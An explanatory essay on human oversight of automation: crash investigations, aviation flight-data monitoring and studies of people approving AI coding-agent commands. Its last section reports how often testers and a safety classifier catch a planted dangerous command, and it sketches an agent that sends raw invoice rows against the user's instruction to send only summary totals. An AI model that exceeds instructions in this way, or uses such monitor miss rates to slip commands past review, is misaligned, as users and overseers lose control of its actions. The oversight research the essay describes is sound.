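Oversight failed mainly because the driver wasn't watching the road. The NTSB estimated that he spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away from it, probably at directions to a charging station. The camera didn't register this as distraction, because a 0.2-second glance at the road reset its five-second timer. It rated him attentive throughout the final five seconds, though he spent four of them looking at the screen.

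Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, has a stricter standard. To earn its top rating, a car must detect glances away from the road that add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and the count resets only after the driver has watched the road for 2 seconds. That rule would probably have triggered another warning in San Antonio, but it might not have saved anyone, because the driver had already received two warnings in half a minute and had gone back to looking at the screen after both.

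The driver may also have failed to recognize what he saw. He told police that he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all." The NTSB cites an experiment in which people who watched very short road clips missed 57% of obvious hazards when only 1% of the clips contained one. The driver's last three glances at the road each lasted 0.4 seconds or less, and on a quiet motorway he had little reason to expect a parked car.

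He also may not have known how much depended on him. Ford had designed the car's cruise control so that above 65 mph it would not slow down for vehicles its sensors had never registered as moving, because it might otherwise brake for signs and bridges. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect the separate emergency braking system to react to a stationary car at night at such speeds. In signal detection terms, Ford had raised the threshold for braking to avoid false alarms and left the driver to respond to the vehicles the car missed as a result. In the owner's manual, Ford told drivers to watch the road at all times but did not mention the 65 mph rule.

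### Facing the road without watching it

Eight days later, another Mach-E with BlueCruise engaged drove at 72 mph through a Philadelphia work zone with a 45 mph limit. It hit a car whose driver had stopped to help another motorist, killing them both. Camera data showed the Ford's driver facing the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash, and the software classified her as attentive with high confidence.

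A still image from 2 seconds before the crash shows the driver holding a dark object that looks like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. NTSB investigators put another driver in the same position in the same model of car. Whenever he looked at a phone held there, the system recorded that he was looking at the road. The investigators couldn't examine the phone of the driver who crashed, so they say only that she was likely using it. They also estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice Pennsylvania's 0.08 standard.

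The Philadelphia crash is better evidence about the weakness of the camera than about the limits of an attentive person, because the driver probably wasn't looking at the obstacle. The Volvo test-track crashes look similar, but those drivers were looking at it.

Her speed would have made the task hard even for a sober driver who was watching. The road's shape allowed a clear view of at least 524 feet. At 71 mph, that distance gives 5 seconds. Braking uses 2.1 of them, which leaves 2.9 seconds to notice and react. At 45 mph, a driver would have had 6.6 seconds to do so. In the illustrative distribution of takeover times used earlier, 35% of drivers need more than 2.9 seconds and 2% need more than 6.6.

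The NTSB concluded that the Ford's driver had "adequate opportunity" to respond. Its analysis makes this point about a car traveling at the speed limit, for which it is convincing, but it is doubtful at the 71 mph she was driving. Another car just ahead of her had swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have blocked her view for part of the five seconds. Investigators couldn't tell whether it had, because the Ford stored only the last 2 seconds of sensor data.

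BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, including in this work zone. Allowing higher speeds gives the driver less time to intervene, even if the camera monitoring her works well.

### A handover too late to use

In March 2018 a test vehicle belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car drove itself, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The sequence in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is short:

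- About 6 seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.
- At 5.6 seconds, the system detected Herzberg. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly.
- At 1.2 seconds, it determined that a collision was imminent.
- At about 1 second, the operator looked up.
- At 0.02 seconds, she began to steer. The car was travelling at 39 mph.

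The obvious failure is again that the operator wasn't looking, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. But Uber's design also relied on her to intervene when it was practically too late to prevent the crash. Once the system judged that it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it did not brake hard to reduce the impact and left that to her. A car going 39 mph and braking at 7.5 metres per second squared needs as much road to stop as it would otherwise cover in 1.2 seconds, so she would have had to brake the instant the system reached its conclusion. She could have prevented the crash only by acting earlier, on what she saw for herself.

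Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while its own system was driving. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019).

After-the-fact review might have helped more here than in most crashes. A camera filmed the operator, who looked away for long periods throughout the trip, and Uber could check such recordings but rarely did. If she or her colleagues had behaved this way on earlier shifts, a reviewer could have found out from a few hours of video before anyone was hurt.

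After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also told investigators that its new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, Fortune reported. For this error, the software change would have helped more than a faster operator.

### Three pilots and one assumption

Asiana flight 214 had three pilots in the cockpit when it struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013, killing three of the 307 people on board. The pilot flying was an experienced captain still training on the Boeing 777. An instructor was monitoring him, and a relief first officer sat behind them. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) traces the accident to a change of automation mode that none of them noticed.

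The aircraft was too high on its approach. At about 1,600 feet, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode he expected to bring it down. The aircraft began to climb instead, because the crew had already set a higher altitude in case they had to abandon the landing. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the engines back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a "hold" mode, in which it stopped maintaining airspeed. The only direct sign was a changed label on a display, which pilots in eye-tracking studies often miss.

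The target speed was 137 knots. The NTSB's early briefings gave these approximate figures:

| Seconds before impact | Height | Airspeed |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 500 feet | 134 knots |
| 16 | 200 feet | 118 knots |
| 8 | 125 feet | 112 knots |
| 3 | Close to the surface | 103 knots |

At 500 feet the airspeed was almost exactly right, but it was falling. The engines were idling, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when it needed about 700. The crew should have abandoned the landing then, but they continued, as did eight of the nine crews that Berman saw with unstable approaches. Those eight recovered before touchdown, and crews learn from such recoveries that continuing usually works.

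By about 200 feet the pilots had realised that they were low and slow, but they didn't begin to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away. The NTSB attributed this delay to surprise, non-standard communication and confusion about roles. The pilots had first failed to monitor the approach properly and then failed to act in time, although two of the three could reach the thrust levers.

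The three pilots all relied on the autothrottle to maintain the speed, so they were not independent checks on each other. The third pilot still helped by calling out, about a minute before impact, that the aircraft was descending too fast. But like the others, he had no reason to suspect the autothrottle, because it normally works.

### A wrong answer with time to spare

The overseers in all these cases were on board and short of time, but a remote assistant who was not short of time made a mistake in a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo robotaxi had stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus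 with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Nobody was hurt. The incident was one of a series of such violations, and Waymo had already issued a recall over them.

The signals were active, the prompt directed the assistant's attention to them, and the car could have waited. This suggests that the assistant failed to recognize the signals, unless the screen didn't show them clearly. The NTSB hasn't yet established why the assistant answered as they did. Four other vehicles had passed the bus before the reply, which may have made it look as if traffic was free to move. Waymo told Senator Markey in a letter that it measures assistants on handling time as well as correctness. Measuring handling time gives assistants a reason to answer quickly.

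A mistaken "No" could have killed a child, while a mistaken "Yes" would have delayed an empty car for perhaps a minute, so an assistant should answer "Yes" at the slightest doubt. A better prompt might, for example, keep the car stopped until the assistant confirms that the stop arms have folded away.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey suggested two other explanations, neither of which fits well: the assistant might not have held a US driving licence, or might have seen an outdated picture because of a slow connection. The assistant worked in Michigan, and the staff Waymo allows to hold only a foreign licence are in the Philippines. An outdated picture would matter only if the bus had changed its signals in the meantime, but its stop arms were still extended when the car passed.

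All seven companies the senator questioned said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, wrote that its vehicles follow a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to. Waymo gave the example of a car that waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

This protects against some errors. A car that detects a cyclist can reject a path that would hit the cyclist, whatever a person advises. But the protection is weaker when the software is unsure, which is also when it most needs advice. The car in Austin requested help because it couldn't tell whether the bus's signals were active, so it had no firm finding against which to check the answer.

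The person also made the outcome worse, because the car had correctly stopped by itself and the person's answer let it drive on. An approval prompt normally protects against harmful actions by a machine, but only if the approver's judgement is better than the machine's caution.

### What the companies disclose

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants answer requests from a shared queue rather than watching the cars, so this ratio isn't directly comparable to the drone example, in which an operator with twelve machines missed three-quarters of the faults. A larger fleet doesn't spread the assistants' attention more thinly unless requests pile up. However, they have no chance to catch an error that a car makes without requesting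 help.

The delays were also modest. Waymo gave a median of 150 milliseconds in one direction for its American centres and 250 for its overseas ones. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected figures from some of the other companies:

| Company | One-way delay |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, worst case 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back |
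| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not given |

These differences hardly matter for remote assistance. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and most of that must be the time a person needs to look and decide. An extra tenth of a second in each direction changes little, particularly when the car is standing still. Tesla's missing figure matters more because Tesla allows its staff to drive cars remotely.

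None of the seven companies would say how often assistants intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and argued that it would mislead, since its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers. May Mobility objected that companies count such sessions differently. These are fair objections to a raw count, which would count a check on whether a seat is clean together with a decision about a school bus, but they don't apply to the share of sessions in which human input changed what the car was going to do, a more useful figure that the senator also requested.

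The staffing numbers don't show how often assistants step in. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides about 400,000 rides in that time, so assistance averages at most 106 seconds per ride. If a typical answer takes 20 seconds, assistants could be stepping in anywhere from almost never to about five times per ride.

In the letter that opened the inquiry, Senator Edward J. Markey's office cited a 2021 Reuters report in which an anonymous former Waymo operator described intervening about 30 times a day. If today's assistants each intervened that often in an eight-hour shift, there would be roughly one intervention for every nine rides. But this is one person's account, and the cars have changed a great deal since.

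### When the intervention does the damage

Tesla's robotaxis have had three reported collisions while a remote operator was driving. In each, the operator had noticed that the car needed help and had taken control, but the intervention itself caused the damage. Oversight failed at the last step, where the overseer's action has to make things better.

Tesla's letter describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. Operators can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software limits them to 10 mph. At 10 mph a car needs 1.3 metres to stop, and a delay of 0.3 seconds adds another 1.3 metres. The car could therefore hit a kerb or a fence a couple of metres away, but a crash at that speed is unlikely to kill anyone inside it.

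A car that has stopped somewhere awkward may be safe enough where it is. A remote driver who moves it would then prevent little harm and might cause some, which is the reverse of the situation in San Antonio. On a motorway, however, a stationary car is itself a serious danger. For such cases, Waymo has built a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

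Tesla hasn't published how many times its operators took over, so we can't tell whether three collisions is a good record. It would be poor if they had taken over 30 times, but good if they had taken over 30,000 times.

### Why these cases give no catch rate

The investigations in this section leave out most of the errors that overseers caught, because a caught error usually causes no crash and nobody investigates it. Suppose the drivers of one fleet face 1,000 dangerous errors and catch 99% of them, while the drivers of another face 20 and catch half. Each fleet has ten crashes. An investigator with ten files from each would find distracted drivers in both and couldn't tell which drivers were better at overseeing.

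The files include some successful reactions, but only because someone else crashed moments later. In San Antonio, a woman driving a Chevrolet without cruise control came upon the same Honda and changed lanes in time. In Philadelphia, the driver who swerved missed the stopped cars, then lost control and hit the barriers. If the Fords had also avoided the stopped cars, there would be no record of the near miss in San Antonio.

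American regulators require carmakers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was in use, but even crashes go uncounted, because carmakers can only report the ones they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators called. Tesla, which detects most of its reported crashes from data that its cars transmit, filed 2,439 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, while Ford filed 35. Comparing these totals would mostly measure how well each company detects crashes. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes.

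Comparing these cases with ordinary driving can hint at whether distraction contributes to crashes. One group of Volvo drivers described earlier spent about a third of their time with partial automation on distracting activities. If distraction had no effect on crashes, the chance of finding it in all three of these car crashes would be about 1 in 27. But this is weak evidence, because investigators choose cases partly for what they can teach, and a crash with a distracted driver and an automated car is an obvious choice.

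A single case can, however, disprove a blanket assurance. The companies said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but in Austin a vehicle followed it. Only the companies have the records needed to determine how often this happens.

### Who absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the human nearest to it, even if that human had little control over it. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the people inside. The operator takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish developed the idea from the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

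The aftermath of the Tempe crash fits this pattern. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber or its officials, according to Streetsblog SF's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019), and the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors did charge the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Yet Uber had decided to switch off the Volvo's emergency braking, remove the second operator and leave the recordings mostly unwatched.

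The strongest reply is that Elish's idea applies to someone with limited control, and this operator had enough control to prevent the death if she had been looking. Her whole job was to watch the road, and she had a wheel and a brake pedal, but she was watching television. The reply is even stronger for the Philadelphia driver, who was drunk.

Both points can be true because they concern different decisions. The operator chose to watch her phone, and Uber chose a design in which one person's lapse in attention could be fatal. Decades of research had already shown that people who monitor reliable machines have such lapses. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. A criminal court that tries only the operator does not have to judge Uber's decisions.

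Blame also affects how the next overseer behaves. Waymo withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake and requires retraining before the assistant can return to live work. This makes sense if the assistant was careless, but if the picture was unclear or the prompt led to a hasty answer, the next assistant will face the same problem.

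## Records examined after the event in aviation and on the road

Accident investigators begin work only after something has gone badly wrong. Airlines also review routine flights to find faults that happened to cause no harm and fix them before they cause any.

### From a flight recorder to a new procedure

This work is called *flight-data monitoring* or, in the United States, Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). It has four steps:

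1. Recorders on board store the aircraft's speed, height, control positions and other values, and the airline downloads them after the flight.
2. Software compares the values with limits the airline has set and flags every *exceedance*, such as an approach flown too fast.
3. An analyst checks whether the exceedance is an isolated event or part of a trend, as Airbus' *Flight Data Analysis (FDA), a Predictive Tool for Safety Management System (SMS)* explains.
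4. If there is a trend, the airline changes its training or procedures and watches whether the exceedances become rarer.

Suppose 1% of an airline's approaches are too fast, but at one airport the software flags 16 out of 400. The usual rate would produce four, and chance alone would produce 16 or more only about once in 200,000 times. The cause is probably something about that airport, such as controllers who keep aircraft high for too long. None of the 16 crews could have discovered this, because each saw one fast approach that ended in a safe landing.

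The software checks every flight rather than a sample, but it flags a problem only if someone has set a limit for it.

Pilots had reason to object to these records, which could be used against them. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, American airlines and pilots' unions spent about ten years working out legal protections with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004) then set out a voluntary programme in which airlines share combined data that don't identify crews. A Department of Transportation rule stops the FAA from using the data for enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

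Inside the airline, only a *gatekeeper*, usually from the pilots' union, can see which crew flew a flagged flight, according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. NBAA's *How to Start a Flight Data Monitoring (FDM) Program*, a guide for business aviation, says gatekeepers sometimes interview the crew about things the recorder missed. It advises against choosing a gatekeeper who can hire, fire or discipline pilots.

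### Reports that people file themselves

Flight data show that an aircraft was too fast but often do not show why, so airlines also ask people to report their own mistakes and close calls. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the NTSB's final report on a collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport, describes the main American systems. Airline staff and air traffic controllers each have a programme in which a committee of managers, union representatives and safety officials reads the reports and looks for remedies. Employers may not discipline anyone based on an accepted report, but the committees reject reports that involve gross negligence, crime or deliberate falsehood. NASA has run a third, confidential system since 1976 and does not tell the regulator who filed the reports.

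These systems miss many close calls. Pilots filed about 18 reports a year of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near Reagan National. Radar tracks showed about 67 encounters a year within 500 feet on just two of the area's helicopter routes. Even if every report had been about one of those encounters, pilots would have reported only about a quarter of them. Some crews never knew how close the other aircraft was, while others saw it but thought the distance was acceptable.

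### Do these programmes reduce accidents?

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Air Safety and the Coefficient of Fiction* (2000) reports a comparison of airline accident rates from 1990 to 1996. Airlines that had analysed flight data for more than 14 years had one-sixth of the world's average accident rate. The rate was higher for airlines with programmes 7 to 14 years old, and higher still for those with newer programmes.

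That is the pattern to expect if flight-data monitoring works but takes years to have an effect. But an airline that paid for monitoring around 1980 probably also had better training and newer aircraft than most of its competitors, and it may have flown to better-equipped airports. The comparison can't separate these advantages from the effect of monitoring. A better test would follow each airline from before it began monitoring to well after.

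Such a test would need many airlines, because accidents are rare. Suppose an airline makes 300,000 flights a year at a risk of one accident per million flights. Over seven years it would expect 2.1 accidents, with a 12% chance of having none even if its monitoring had no effect.

Exceedances are much more common, so an airline can soon tell whether a new procedure has reduced them. This evidence is useful but indirect, and pilots who know the limits may learn to fly just inside them, much as Tesla drivers learned to satisfy a sensor on the steering wheel. The case for monitoring therefore rests mainly on strong logic and on a correlation that is compatible with a large effect or none.

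### The last two minutes over the Potomac

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The helicopter was following a charted path called Route 4 down the Potomac River. The jet was circling to land on runway 33, and its approach crossed that path.

One controller was handling both aeroplanes and helicopters, which use separate radio frequencies. The crews could hear him but not each other.

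| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 117 | He tells the helicopter about the jet, 6.5 nautical miles away. The helicopter's instructor reports it in sight and asks for "visual separation". The controller approves |
| About 90 | The number of aircraft he is handling rises to 12 |
| 26 | An automatic conflict alert sounds in the tower |
| 20 | He asks the helicopter whether it has the jet in sight |
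| 17 | He tells it to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter presses a microphone switch, which blocks the words "pass behind" |
| 15 | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight and asks for visual separation. The controller approves |
| 1 | The jet's crew pull up |

Under visual separation, a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. The controller's part resembled answering an approval prompt, because he had to accept or refuse a request without being able to check the claim that the helicopter's crew could see the jet. The jet was one of five aeroplanes approaching in the dark, and the NTSB concluded that the instructor in the helicopter had not positively identified it. The crew also didn't know that the jet would cross their path, because poor reception had kept them from hearing the word "circling".

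The controller could also have ordered either aircraft to turn or climb, and the NTSB found that a standard safety alert with such an order could have averted the collision. He would have had to issue it quickly. In a study of expert tower controllers that the NTSB cites, average times to detect an abnormal event ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. This controller reacted fast, about 6 seconds after the alert he received, but his question used up some of the time he had left.

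The alert gave him little reason for alarm. It sounded the same for every kind of conflict, and investigators heard it in the background of 18 of the tower's radio transmissions from the previous half-hour. Researchers estimate that 81% to 87% of such alerts are a nuisance and need no response.

The controller was also overloaded. He exchanged 29 radio messages with aircraft in the last two minutes, and he later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" about ten minutes earlier, when he was handling fewer aircraft. Enough staff were on duty to give the helicopters their own controller. The supervisor who could have ordered this had been supervising for more than two hours without a break, and the NTSB thought he had probably become less alert.

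### Fifteen thousand earlier encounters

Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. That is 390 times a month. In 85 of these cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Several organisations had records of the danger:

| Record | What it held | Why it led to no change |
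|---|---|---|
| Cockpit traffic warnings | 5,328 warnings caused by helicopters, 2021–2024 | About half of the airliners using the airport didn't save these warnings for review |
| Radar tracks | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two routes, 2018–2025 | The FAA used the tracks mainly to study efficiency |
| Risk-scoring software | 874 flagged encounters, June 2022 to May 2025 | FAA reviewers looked mostly for broken rules and classed none as a near collision |
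| Airline pilots' reports | 85 close calls with helicopters, 2020–2024 | Helicopter operators were mostly unaware of their part in close calls |
| Army near-miss reports | None from the area | Army pilots hardly used the system |

By one common measure, Reagan National looked safer than average. Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens, and it issued 13.9 such instructions per 10,000 flights near the airport, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the system gives no instructions to a descending aircraft below 900 feet, where it would produce too many false alarms, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. Anyone who reviewed only these instructions could not have seen the danger on that approach.

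The Army had no flight-data monitoring for its helicopters, although Defense Department policy required it. An Army official said nobody had funded it. Half the helicopter flights on the relevant part of Route 4 went above the permitted height at least once. The NTSB thought reviewers of Army flight data would probably have noticed this and asked why. They might then have found that the error allowed in the helicopter's altimeter was too large for such a narrow space.

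After a collision, it is easy to read warnings into old records. Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably legal, with a pilot keeping the other aircraft in view, and 113 airports had a higher rate of climb-or-descend instructions. An analyst who warned about every airport with similar figures would have raised many false alarms.

This defence is weak for Route 4, though, because anyone could have worked out from charts, without counting encounters, how close the aircraft could come. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet over the east bank would have had only about 75 feet between it and a jet on the normal path to runway 33, and less if it strayed towards the middle of the river. The FAA's own rules required a yearly review of the helicopter charts, but it couldn't produce records of any for this area.

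The lack of a collision in these encounters was also poor evidence of safety. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, its probability could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which is about one in 5,000 for 15,214 encounters. At 390 encounters a month, the 39-month record on its own was consistent with a rate of almost one collision a year.

After a military helicopter nearly hit a regional jet in the same place in 2013, controllers from the tower formed a working group and proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. They repeated the proposal in later years, but it failed, and members did not recall senior managers explaining why. The group also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on helicopter charts. The FAA refused because hotspots mark dangers on the ground.

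The controllers had correctly identified the fault but had no power to change the chart. The managers who had that power didn't act, despite having more data than anyone else. Sterz and colleagues would say the controllers had epistemic access without causal power. Better software for detecting close encounters would not have solved that problem.

### The cameras on Austin's school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its red lights and stop arms. Buses in Austin carry cameras that photograph any vehicle that fails to stop. The school district began reporting Waymo's driverless cars for this at the start of the 2025–26 school year.

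The federal inquiry began with a different recording, a 22 September video of a Waymo car illegally passing a bus that was unloading children, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened the inquiry on 17 October, reasoning that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very probably done the same thing before.

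Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 violations and asked the company to stop driving while children were being picked up and dropped off. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles on 10 December because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus moved off again too early, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The recall required only a software update, which Waymo had finished by 17 November, as Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported.

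The review had worked fairly well up to this point, and every car had a correction eight weeks after the September video. But the violations continued, and the district reported more on 12 and 14 January 2026. The first was the case in which a remote assistant gave a stopped car the wrong answer. A change that keeps a car from moving off too early on its own may not prevent that error. The two errors look the same on a bus camera, and only the company's records could distinguish them.

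In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had fixed the fault. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

This sounds as if the update did nothing, but it need not mean that. About three months of the school year had passed before the update, and about nine months of term have passed since. If the update had halved the rate of violations, 60% of them would still have come after it:

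$$\frac{9 \times 0.5}{3 \times 1 + 9 \times 0.5} = 0.6$$

This assumes that NHTSA counted incidents equally well throughout the period. More people may have reported them after the recall made the news, which would raise the later share further. The figure does show that the violations continued after the update.

St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. This is encouraging but weaker than having no violations, because a citation requires a camera or a witness and an authority willing to issue it. The period also includes the summer holidays. St-Pierre also gives school counts of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The difference may partly reflect how well each city records them.

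### When outsiders can't read the record

The Austin district didn't depend on Waymo for evidence because it owned the cameras. Most outside reviewers have to rely on data that the manufacturer chooses to store and release.

After the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB pointed out that no federal rule requires cars to record what a partial-automation system was doing before a crash, so each manufacturer decides what to keep. Police, investigators and regulators may therefore be unable to establish whether the car or the driver was steering. The data that Ford's cars sent to the company did not include direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, which helps explain why Ford learned of both crashes so late.

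Companies that run automated cars must send NHTSA a description of each crash, which is the most useful part of the record. Tesla was the only company to black out every description, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Tesla argued that competitors could use the descriptions to judge its progress. In May 2026 it released all 17 descriptions of its robotaxi crashes, covering July 2025 to March 2026.

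Most of the 17 crashes were not the Tesla's fault. In eight, another road user ran into the Tesla, and in six of those the Tesla was standing still. One more involved a dog. In another six, the Tesla was driving itself and hit an object such as a chain, a kerb or a trailer hitch.

The remaining two crashes happened while a remote operator was driving. One operator drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph, causing a minor injury, and the other hit a construction barricade at 9 mph. All 17 reports listed the automated system as engaged, so without the descriptions a reviewer would have blamed the software for these two crashes as well. They were the most important of the 17 for studying human oversight, and nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could have identified them.

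Tesla's concern about competitors may have been sincere, but other companies published detailed accounts and stayed in business. Airlines compromise between openness and secrecy by pooling flight data without naming crews. An outside contractor combines the data for more than 250 participating organisations, but only they can see much of the result. Even the NTSB had limited access to it when investigating the Washington collision.

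### From a finding to a change

When an error usually does no harm, the early cases serve as warnings, and there were thousands of them near Reagan National. A controller who watched one helicopter pass safely below a jet had no reason to intervene. The controllers' working group saw the pattern partly from experience, so a person who monitors in real time can also review past events by thinking back over last month's shifts.

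A database deletion gives no such warning. The school-bus violations are an intermediate case, because a car that passes a bus usually hits nobody, but each violation that reviewers learned from also put children at risk.

A finding can't prevent anything until someone with authority acts on it, which can take far longer than the review. The FAA removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from its charts 44 days after the collision, more than eleven years after the controllers first asked for a change.

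The NTSB has asked the FAA to define a "close proximity encounter" objectively, publish a database of these encounters and promptly notify everyone involved in a near collision. Notification may help, since one helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off climb-or-descend instructions in airliners.

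## Experiments with people overseeing AI agents

Researchers can plant errors more easily with AI agents than with cars or aircraft, because they only have to change a few words on a screen and don't risk a crash. By late 2026, several teams had planted errors or observed how people handled the ones agents made on their own.

### One dangerous command

The largest experiment appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a classifier replaces most approval prompts by checking each command before it runs and blocking those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

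To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them caught the command, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

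| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the person and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

The gain is small partly because the testers refused few commands, and partly because they tended to miss the same ones as the classifier. The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six.

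Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue probably explains some of this drop, which looks like a steeper version of the decline Mackworth found among his clock watchers, but it may not explain all of it. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. Testers who got through 50 prompts may include more of the fastest clickers, who might have approved the command at the start as well.

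The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers do. They had no stake in the codebase, and they may have guessed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a test environment. But they also knew they were being evaluated, and they saw one dangerous command in a few dozen prompts, which is probably far more than most programmers see. These biases work in opposite directions, so the catch rate in real work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. Each person had only one chance to catch a dangerous command, so the experiment also can't show whether everyone catches one in seven or a careful seventh of people catch them all.

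The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment, and the catch rates mean little without one. The testers' rate can be roughly estimated from ordinary work, where users of the product refuse about 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at that rate, their sensitivity (*d′*) was about 0.8, which is better than guessing but far below the 2.93 of the skilled overseer imagined earlier.

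Anthropic was also evaluating its own product, on the kind of command the product is designed to block. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows coding agents closely, agreed in his commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval. But he pointed out that it would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's related claims about hidden malicious instructions.

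These doubts affect the exact figures more than the ranking, because they are unlikely to account for a gap of 75 percentage points. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is consistent with its results if someone expecting one important command reads it more carefully than a tester reads the fiftieth routine one, but the experiment didn't test that.

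### What the prompt shows

A permission prompt can also fail because it doesn't show what makes the action harmful. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know what the file contains.

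*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four prompts on requests that included many of this kind. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each prompt, each judged 12 requests, six of them unsafe. The *d′* values below come from applying the earlier formula to the pooled answers.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Median time | *d′* |
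|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 s | 1.26 |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 s | 1.45 |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 s | 1.60 |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 s | 1.77 |

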